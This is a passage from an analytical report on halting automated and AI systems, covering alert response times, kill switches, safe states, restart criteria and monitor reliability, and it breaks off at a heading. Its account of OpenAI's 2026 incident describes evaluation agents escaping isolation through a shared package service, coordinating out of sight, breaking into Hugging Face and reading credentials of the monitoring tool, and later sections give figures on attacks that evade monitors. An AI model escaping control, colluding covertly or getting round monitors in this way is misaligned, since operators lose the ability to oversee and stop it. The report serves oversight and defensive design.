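No analysis of a purely report-only log can estimate the effect of blocking. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use records of decisions made one way to estimate how another way would have worked. These methods need some past cases in which the decision being studied was actually made. The refund company's gateway let every payment through, so the log contains no blocked payments to use for such an estimate.

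The company can create those cases by blocking a random tenth of the flagged refunds and letting the rest proceed. With about 1,000 flags a month, that gives 100 blocked refunds and 900 for comparison. It can count how often refunds in each group lead to another payment attempt, a complaint or a lost customer. If none of the 100 blocks leads to a workaround, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent for the workaround rate. McMahon and colleagues used much the same design when they phoned only some of their high-risk patients.

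The random choice should be made per customer, not per request, so that a fraudster can't get a payment through by asking again. If an action would be intolerable even once, the company should leave it out of the random choice and block it from the start.

Software engineers call this kind of launch a canary release. It limits the damage from a bad rule, but with only a tenth of flagged refunds blocked, about eight of the nine bad ones flagged each month would still go out. The company could therefore block a tenth for one week, half for the next, and then every flagged refund, unless complaints or workarounds exceed a limit set beforehand. The first week would include only about 25 blocks, enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one.

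Volunteers are a less reliable test group. People who choose a new mode may do different work from those who never change their settings, so their rate of false stops may not apply to everyone else. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, was optional before it became the default on several plans in August 2026, and it stayed optional for longer on the Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through its API or a cloud platform.

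Full enforcement removes some of the evidence that report-only mode provided. The company eventually learns from a complaint or its accounts whether a refund it allowed was fraudulent, but it may never find out about one it blocked. It could keep letting through a random one in fifty of the flagged refunds below 50 dollars and check each one later. If the share of honest customers among them began to rise, the company would know that the rule had become less accurate. Each bad refund allowed this way would cost less than 50 dollars.

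## Whether alerts lead to a stop in time

If staff acted on every report in time, a company could leave its switch in report-only mode for good. The monitor would flag a suspicious refund, a person would look at it, and that person would stop the agent if necessary. No rule would block an honest customer without somebody's decision. This works as long as

time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

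Reviewers can't stop a single fraudulent refund in time, because the bank accepts the payment within seconds, before anyone has read the alert. But when a fraudster sends forty requests over an afternoon, most of the money is still in the company's account an hour after the first alert, and staff could stop all but the first few payments.

The formula also assumes that people who get an alert in time will stop the system. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, people who got an alert had two weeks to stop the system and did not stop it.

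### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, gives an hour-by-hour record of what the agents did and when staff found out. The agents were working on training tasks and on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had designed their environment to keep them isolated, but they shared a service that supplied software packages, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet.

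| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access at about this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Nothing on record |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
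| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Investigated an alert, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, six minutes after midnight | Nothing on record |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
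| 20 July | | Connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in and blocked the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The response to the 27 June alert was a failure to act. The responders correctly traced the network scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. This was two weeks before the first data left Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice to carry on. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so a network scan looked like part of the task.

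OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July, but its response addressed the service rather than the agents. It rebuilt the service, closed the weakness the agents had used, and restarted the evaluations two days later. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet by another route. Some of them ran on a model that had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the server did not change what that model had learned.

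One OpenAI team had seen the message board in May, and the 27 June responders had identified it. But on 5 and 6 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that it existed or understand why it mattered.

On 19 July staff decided to stop the agents but took five and a half hours to begin. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A slow response to a capable agent can therefore also leave the operator unable to shut it down. At 17:34, three minutes before responders started to shut down the runs, one agent solved its evaluation problem.

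### The procedure OpenAI adopted afterwards

OpenAI has since connected its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

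Under the new rule, somebody has to justify letting the evaluation run, and it is paused if people are unsure. On 27 June, it would have stopped only if somebody had argued for stopping it.

But the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. The alert on 27 June was accurate, because an agent had scanned the network. A responder who thought scanning was normal in a hacking test could still have dismissed it as false. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had happened by 27 June, so such a list would have left much less to the on-call responder's judgement.

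Responders also need to find everything they want to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the break-in. It later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. It is building tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

In a separate August statement, OpenAI said the monitoring was mandatory for reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and for evaluations, whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

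Filtering alerts before they reach a person spares responders many false alarms, but each check takes time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automatic checks. Probes look for suspicious patterns inside the model, a second model reviews the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent examines what that reviewer flags. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes a further automatic step for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network records.

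The time it takes to stop an agent depends partly on how often the reviewer checks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in training runs for the most advanced models, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. If it meets this target and its other two, the slowest acceptable response will take about 90 minutes, with 30 minutes each for the check, the notice and the decision.

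On 19 July, the two later limits, counted from the alert at 12:03, would have paused the agents by 13:03, before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. These limits would be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in its first minute.

### What the replay of July can show

OpenAI claimed in August that its new monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company said it had replayed the recorded activity and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach.

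The monitors weren't running during the July evaluations, and Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a check of the replay. The people who built and tuned the system already knew how the incident had unfolded, which makes a good result easier to get.

It is also unclear when the 30 hours began. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first exposed internal data. An alert within half an hour of that access would have given three days' warning. The replay's 30-hour figure fits a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and got past the network controls. If the 30 hours began with that escape, either the replay left out the earlier access or the monitor didn't flag it.

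Even if the thirty-hour figure is right, it only concerns when staff would have been paged. Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the agents, since the response took 90 minutes. But the June alert gave staff far more than thirty hours' warning, and they let the evaluation continue. The rule on when to pause probably matters more than paging staff earlier.

Outsiders can't easily determine whether alerts lead to a stop in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered questions from Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on 2 September but didn't send them the logs of the incident. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

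A real incident in September is better evidence because nobody had tuned the monitor to it in advance. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that this let the team investigate while the run was still going, so the published times don't show how quickly the run stopped. A single incident that the monitor caught also can't show how many it misses.

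OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

### A stop that doesn't wait for a person

In its letter to the two representatives, OpenAI said it was building automated shutdown. Its stated aim is a set of graded responses, with fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. On 9 November 2026 it announced a system that provides much of what this requires.

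OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's identification number with Control Room to confirm that the job may continue. To stop a job, someone marks its number as terminated, and the software rejects the job's next request.

OpenAI puts the maximum time between the stop instruction and the last output at 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to caching, where the system stores recent permissions for a short time so it doesn't have to look up every request. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests. OpenAI placed the stop where the models run, rather than in the code for individual jobs, because researchers constantly rewrite that code.

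The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that the monitoring system may stop a job without an instruction from a person, depending on the details and severity. This goes beyond the procedure OpenAI described in August, in which responders decided whether to stop a job.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to intervene. If that decision comes an hour after the suspicious act, the switch accounts for about 1 per cent of the delay. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would make automatic stops noticeably faster but hardly affect stops that wait for a human decision. The company has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how often it did so by mistake.

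Control Room also stops only the model's output, so the job's other code and anything the agents have left elsewhere may keep running. In July, the agents installed software on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Cutting off the models would have stopped new instructions, but somebody would still have had to remove the software.

### Knight Capital, Tempe and Davis station

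People ignored or never received warnings about automated systems long before AI agents existed. In a 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed one of the most expensive cases, at the American trading firm Knight Capital.

Knight Capital had updated the software that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, an internal system began emailing staff about an error in that software. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, the server without the update ran old code that kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

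The people trying to fix the fault made it worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and the same fault then appeared on those servers too. Knight had a limit of two million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to any automatic control. The firm accumulated positions of about 6.65 billion dollars, so at the average rate it would have reached the limit in about a second.

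In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed the car to wait one second instead of braking hard, because the company was worried about false alarms. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

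Uber had replaced an automatic stop with a human driver, who was looking at her phone. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she braked only after the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. But even an attentive driver who waited for the warning would have braked too late, since people need at least half a second to react.

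The riders who passed Steven McCluskey, the man caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026, had more time than that. He fell at Davis station shortly before five in the morning. Perez recounts that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. Nobody had pressed the stop button before then, although it had the legally required markings.

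Indifference may not explain why bystanders didn't stop the escalator sooner. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Two riders tried to help McCluskey but apparently didn't think to stop the escalator. The quicker response there in July, after the publicity campaign, suggests that people can learn to think of the button, though one rescue is weak evidence.

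### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

Perez also looked for stops in some 1,400 reports of AI incidents. He had two language models from different companies classify the reports independently, under a protocol he had fixed beforehand, and kept 1,213. He found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of these, or about 970 incidents.

Many of the incidents may never have produced an alert, so the figures don't show that four out of five alerts fail. Collections of this kind also record harm that happened, so they rarely include cases where an operator halted an agent before anything went wrong, and this makes stops look rarer than they are. They also leave out harm that nobody noticed and presumably nobody stopped, which makes stops look more common than they are. The two language models could both have made the same mistakes, especially where a news report didn't mention whether anyone had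 intervened.

Where a stop would have been possible, Perez asked whether the obstacle was a lack of legal authority or of technical means. It was mostly a lack of authority or of an institution to act for false information and for economic and social harm, and mostly a lack of technical means for physical harm and AI agents.

OpenAI's staff seem to have had both the power and the switch needed for a stop on 27 June; nobody has suggested otherwise. They lacked a rule for what evidence was enough to justify one. Perez's theory includes such a rule, which he calls the "epistemic trigger", but a count of missing powers and switches would not show that it was absent.

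### When a person can replace an automatic stop

The cases differ enormously in how much time people had.

| Case | Time people had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | 0.2 seconds from the warning to the impact | The driver braked too late |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89 minutes from the first email to the market's opening | Nobody treated the emails as a warning |
| Davis station, 2026 | Some twenty minutes | Riders passed by until an employee pressed the button |
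| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | 2 hours 40 minutes from the alert to the reading of the secrets | Staff began the stop after 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | Two weeks from the alert to the break-in | Staff advised against a stop |

Tempe was the only case in which the time was too short for any human to respond. In the other cases, people had time to act, and a faster alert alone would have changed little.

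An automatic stop deals with both problems, since it is fast and nobody has to be persuaded to act. But somebody still has to decide in advance what should trigger it. If OpenAI had set its switch to halt any evaluation in which an agent scanned a network, the switch would have prevented the July break-in but also interrupted evaluations in which agents are supposed to scan networks. Deciding which scans are acceptable is easier with a week to think than in the middle of the night. However, a reviewer can see the particular case, which the person writing the rule can't, and may know, for instance, that a supervisor has approved an unusual refund.

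When harm builds up over minutes or hours, an operator can use both a report-only mode and live shutdown. Suppose a fraudster sends a company forty refund requests, six minutes apart, and the first payment sets off an alert. The company's reviewers answer 90% of alerts within ten minutes, but the other 10% go unread until the next morning.

| Arrangement | Payments lost when someone answers | Payments lost when nobody does | Average |
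|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers answer within 10 minutes | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |
| Reviewers answer within 5 minutes | 1 | 40 | 4.9 |
| Automatic pause after 10 minutes without an answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Automatic block on each flagged payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the reviewers' response time saves less than one payment on average, because most of the loss comes from unread alerts. The automatic pause removes that loss and still gives a person the first chance to decide. OpenAI is working on the same idea, a mechanism that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.

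The last row looks best because the table leaves out the effect on honest customers. If the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a month, the automatic block stops all 1,000 refunds, while the pause affects only the hundred or so whose alerts go unanswered. The company could reduce that number further by pausing only repeated payments to the same account.

None of this helps with an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting the customer table. The switch still has to block that kind of action or hold it for approval.

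A company that relies on its reviewers should measure how fast they respond. It could send them unannounced test alerts, including some at night and on holidays, and record how long each one takes to produce a stop. The slowest responses matter more than the average. Even if 30 tests all lead to a stop in time, as many as one in ten real alerts might not, by the rule of three.

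## What a wrong stop costs and whether a halted system is safe

Reading a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. If the same alarm shuts down the refund service, customers also can't use it, so the company has to decide how likely harm must be to justify a shutdown.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, S the cost of a needless stop, and H the harm that a needed stop averts, after deducting the disruption the stop itself causes. Stopping on an alarm saves *p*H on average and wastes (1 − *p*)S. It is worthwhile if the first amount is larger, which means

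*p* > S / (S + H).

Suppose fraud has got worse, and each bad refund the monitor catches is now the first of about 111 that the fraudster will collect unless somebody stops the agent. At $900 each, those refunds total about $100,000. The company can pause all refunds for 90 minutes while staff look for the cause. The pause turns away about 200 honest customers at a cost of $5 each, or $1,000 in total. S is therefore $1,000, H is $99,000, and the threshold is 1 per cent.

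The monitor that flags 1 per cent of harmless runs is not quite accurate enough to justify pausing on every alarm. Only 0.9 per cent of its alarms are right, so each pause would lose the company about 100 dollars on average. The monitor that flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs is right in 8 per cent of its alarms, and each pause saves about 7,000 dollars on average.

A cheaper response needs less certainty. The table assumes that holding one payment costs two dollars in the reviewer's time and the customer's patience.

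| Response to an alarm | S | H | Threshold | Worth it if 0.9% of alarms are right? | Worth it if 8% are right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment for a reviewer | $2 | $898 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse one payment | $5 | $900 | 0.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Pause all refunds for 90 minutes | $1,000 | $99,000 | 1% | No | Yes |
| Stop all refunds for a day | $16,500 | $83,500 | 16.5% | No | No |

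The threshold only shows whether a response beats doing nothing, not which response is best. The company can often combine two responses. It can hold the first suspicious payment, then pause the service if a reviewer finds that the payment is fraudulent. It risks a few more payments while it waits for the reviewer.

The formula also uses the same S for every stop, which is wrong if stops are frequent. The better monitor still raises about 109 alarms a month, and pausing for 90 minutes on each would shut down the service for nearly a quarter of the month. Many customers would leave for good, and S would be far above 1,000 dollars.

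For a large company, S can be high. IT Pro's *$600bn lost every year to downtime as organizations battle hidden costs* reports that unplanned downtime costs an average of $15,000 a minute for the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. At that rate, an hour's stop costs $900,000. If an alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being right, it would justify that stop only if the stop averted more than $89 million of harm.

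### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The person who orders a stop may not bear the losses it causes, and may therefore underestimate S. In June 2026 the US government ordered a stop, and the losses fell on Anthropic and its customers.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block risky requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one.

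According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its findings to the administration on the night of 11 June. An official said the government spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

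The models kept running for about nine hours after the call, so headlines about a 90-minute shutdown are misleading. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post, includes a log of test requests that Willison sent to Fable 5 about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

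The directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that a company that already knew its users' citizenship could have blocked only foreign users, although it would also have had to show that the model's resellers did the same. Without a narrow switch, American customers lost access too, which raised S.

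H is harder to judge. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the stop averted very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders check its account. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

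A stop can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They feared it would weaken American cyber defences, since defenders use such models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### What the withdrawal cost customers

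Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* describes the notice to developers. New sessions in Anthropic's products would run on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, but sessions already running on Fable 5 would end with an error. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that some developers' automated work froze mid-task and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

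The best measurement of the longer effect comes from programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment on pull requests, which are software changes that programmers submit for review. The researchers could tell which ones came from Fable 5 because Claude Code includes the model's name in its work by default. Their result, stated in the title, suggests that users' output fell little when they lost the stronger model for under three weeks. The researchers found the same result for ordinary model upgrades, which interrupted nobody.

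But the study doesn't measure the disruption caused by the stop itself. It leaves out the first weekend, when frozen tasks would have done the most damage, because pull requests opened just after a switch may contain code written before it. The study also warns that the Fable 5 users who moved to Opus 4.8 may have slowed it down for everyone else.

The timing also limited the harm. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, so few organisations depended on it. Suspending a model that had run companies' customer service for a year would probably have harmed them much more.

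### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could use another model while they waited, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can put people in danger.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

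The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted more than 1,500 stalled Waymos. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the city's whole fleet at about 1,000, so SFCTA's figure may count stops rather than cars. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars obstructed emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cautions that its records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

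Waymo's confirmation request is a form of hold for approval, and it failed because all the cars needed help at once. The refund company could have the same problem. Suppose its rule normally holds two refunds an hour and its one reviewer can clear twelve. If the order database fails, the rule may hold all 140 requests that arrive each hour, and the queue will grow by 128 an hour. A company that staffs for an average day will have too few reviewers when conditions make its agents uncertain.

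Waymo eventually suspended the service, and the safe state for its cars was to be parked. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as saying that it told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

In another accident, pulling over was more dangerous than staying still. On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later recalled its software so that its cars would stay still after a collision of this kind.

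A designer who had learned only from the Cruise accident might have made every car stop when in doubt, which would have made the December blackout worse. The safe state depends on what is around the car, which the car may detect incorrectly. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

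### A safe state for a software agent

A refund agent pays a refund in several steps, so halting it can leave the work half done. The consequences depend on which step it has reached.

| Last thing the agent did | What the stop leaves behind | What may happen if the agent simply restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order | Nothing to repair | Nothing |
| Sent a payment request, with no reply yet | A payment that may or may not have gone out | It pays twice |
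| Received the bank's confirmation | A refunded order that still looks unpaid | It pays twice |
| Marked the order as refunded | A customer who has heard nothing | The customer asks again |

The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference number and save it before contacting the bank. If the bank refuses any second request with the same number, the agent can't make the same payment twice. After a stop, staff ask the bank about every reference that has no recorded outcome. The company could then define its safe state as the agent being unable to start new payments and staff knowing the outcome of every payment it had already started. Cancelling the agent's key prevents new payments, but staff still have to find out what happened to the earlier ones. An orderly stop leaves fewer to trace because it lets the agent finish its current payment first, as a category 1 machine stop finishes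 the current movement before cutting the power.

Some of what an agent does before a stop can't be rolled back. Staff can remove a wrong "refunded" mark from an order, but they can only ask a fraudster to return money, and they can't unsend an email. The company should therefore put the irreversible step as late as possible. If the agent completes every check before it contacts the bank, a stop during the checks leaves nothing to undo.

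Staff should also undo only what the faulty runs did. Restoring the whole database from that morning's backup would erase a day of valid orders along with the records of the bad refunds, and it would not recover the money the bank had already sent. To identify which changes to undo, the company needs a log that links each change to the run that made it.

A rollback can also destroy evidence. If staff restore a server before copying it, they may lose the logs that show what the agent did. Ending the agent's process may also erase information that exists only in memory. It is better to cancel the payment key first, which stops the loss, then copy the agent's messages, tool calls, model version and active rules to storage that the agent can't change, and end the process last. But if the agent can do harm without the key, for example by attacking other machines, the company has to cut it off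 at once and accept that some evidence may disappear.

Operators need to have collected evidence before they stop a system. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. In its June statement, the company acknowledges that this policy has real costs with customers, some of whom presumably don't want a supplier to store their data.

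The law gives operators little help with any of this. Perez notes that the EU AI Act doesn't define a safe state, and that none of the seven binding instruments he found gives a complete account of what to preserve or when a system may resume. The Act's stop-button requirement may not apply to an AI agent at all, because agents don't necessarily count as high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). An agent that only pays shop refunds probably wouldn't. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill introduced in September, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write standards for controlling agents. Those standards could include a definition of a safe state.

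### Doing the work without the agent

Customers still ask for refunds while the agent is off. If a trained employee can process twelve requests an hour, the company would need twelve people on duty at all times to keep up with 140 requests an hour. If it has kept only four, they can process 48 an hour, and about 2,200 customers are waiting after one day. The plan should therefore specify which requests employees handle first.

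The four employees may also be slower than the company expects. People who have spent two years approving an agent's decisions may not remember how to check an order themselves, newer staff may never have done it, and the company may have removed the screens they would need. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, says that when a company has redesigned a whole process around AI, losing the model disrupts the process and not just one feature. This is his opinion, but the refund company can test its own staff. It could have them handle a tenth of the requests without the agent for one day every quarter, and record how many they complete and how many mistakes they make.

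Switching to a second model is quicker than finding twelve people, but a trial of the first model gives little evidence about the second. Gartner advises companies not to rely on a supplier's automatic replacement, and to pause any work that can't tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour. For some work no weaker model will do, and people have to take over. Switching models also doesn't help if the fault is in the agent's instructions or permissions, because the second model will have the same ones.

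### Who may restart the system, and on what proof

The cost threshold also applies to a restart. Suppose a restarted agent would lose 100,000 dollars a day if the fault is still there. Each further day of full stop costs 16,500 dollars, so restarting is worthwhile once the chance that the fault remains falls below 16.5 per cent. If staff can handle a third of the requests by hand, the stop costs 11,000 dollars a day before wages, and the company can wait until the chance falls below 11 per cent, which gives it time to look for better proof that the fault is gone.

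On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with access through other companies' clouds to follow. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

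This was better evidence than a promise to be careful, because a second organisation had tested the fix. Still, the fix mostly addressed one known technique, and it made false stops more common. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A company that restarts with a stricter monitor should count the extra false stops among the incident's harms.

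The refund company could restart in stages too.

| What the agent may do | Proof required first |
|---|---|
| Draft refunds, which staff check and pay | Staff have found the cause and traced every open payment |
| Pay refunds below 50 dollars itself | The corrected system has refused the known bad requests in repeated replays |
| Pay all refunds up to the old cap | A week of small refunds has brought no bad payment, and false stops are within the limit |

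The proof has to address what caused the harm. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, it had repaired the package service, but the agents that had abused it were largely unchanged.

The company should also decide in advance who can approve each stage. The payments team knows the system best, but it is also under pressure from a queue of angry customers, so somebody outside the team, such as the head of fraud control, should have to agree. The agent's keys should stay cancelled until both have approved. Many servers automatically restart stopped programs, so an agent with working keys could start paying refunds again before anyone has looked at the evidence.

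## How reliable a switch must be and how that is shown

Suppose one of the refund company's agents starts sending money to a fraudster. If the monitor notices 90 per cent of such cases, staff act in time on 80 per cent of its alerts, and the actuator works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a timely stop is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.999 = 0.72.

In 100 such cases, the monitor would miss 10, staff would act too late in 18, and the actuator would probably not fail at all.

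| Improvement | Chance of a timely stop |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| An actuator that never fails | 72% |
| A monitor that notices 99% of cases | 79% |
| Staff who act in time on 95% of alerts | 85% |
| Both the better monitor and the faster staff | 94% |

A company that buys a better actuator gains almost nothing until it also improves the monitor and the response. These parts also affect each other. If staff respond well to obvious fraud but badly to subtle fraud, a monitor that catches more subtle fraud will lower the share of alerts they act on.

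### What monitors catch in tests

For its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used simulated attacks to test a monitor that watches its employees' agents. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic runs, 98 per cent of 46 runs from outside researchers, all 37 runs in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and all five real sessions edited by hand to include an attack. The result on those five sessions is still compatible with a monitor that misses 45 per cent of such attacks.

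In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared two versions of a newer monitor. The later version writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test | 94% | 97% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 90% | 87% |
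| The same cases after a long harmless transcript | 68% | 63% |
| Real internal runs with reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy a human tester found | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

Monitors have improved a lot since 2025, when the best one Anthropic tested could catch 80 per cent of side tasks only by wrongly flagging more than 20 per cent of harmless runs. For the refund company, that rate would produce more than 20,000 false alarms a month, compared with about 1,000 for a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tests used different agents.

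The human tester worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and spent three weeks attacking the system. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor could miss nearly everything if a model knew certain strategies. The same monitor can score 100 per cent or close to zero depending on who designed the attack, so no single figure from the table can be used as the 0.9 in the chain.

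The monitor's score also overstates how many incidents reach a person. At Anthropic, a second stage discards 95 per cent of the monitor's flags, and about 30 summaries a week go to a researcher. When staff inserted five test attacks into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. In real use, it discarded the monitor's flags on two incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic did not test the whole pipeline against runs designed to evade it.

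People who approve actions also make mistakes. In the February report, Anthropic describes its employees' review of commands as weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggests that reviewers become less careful because almost every command they review is harmless.

### What the monitor doesn't read

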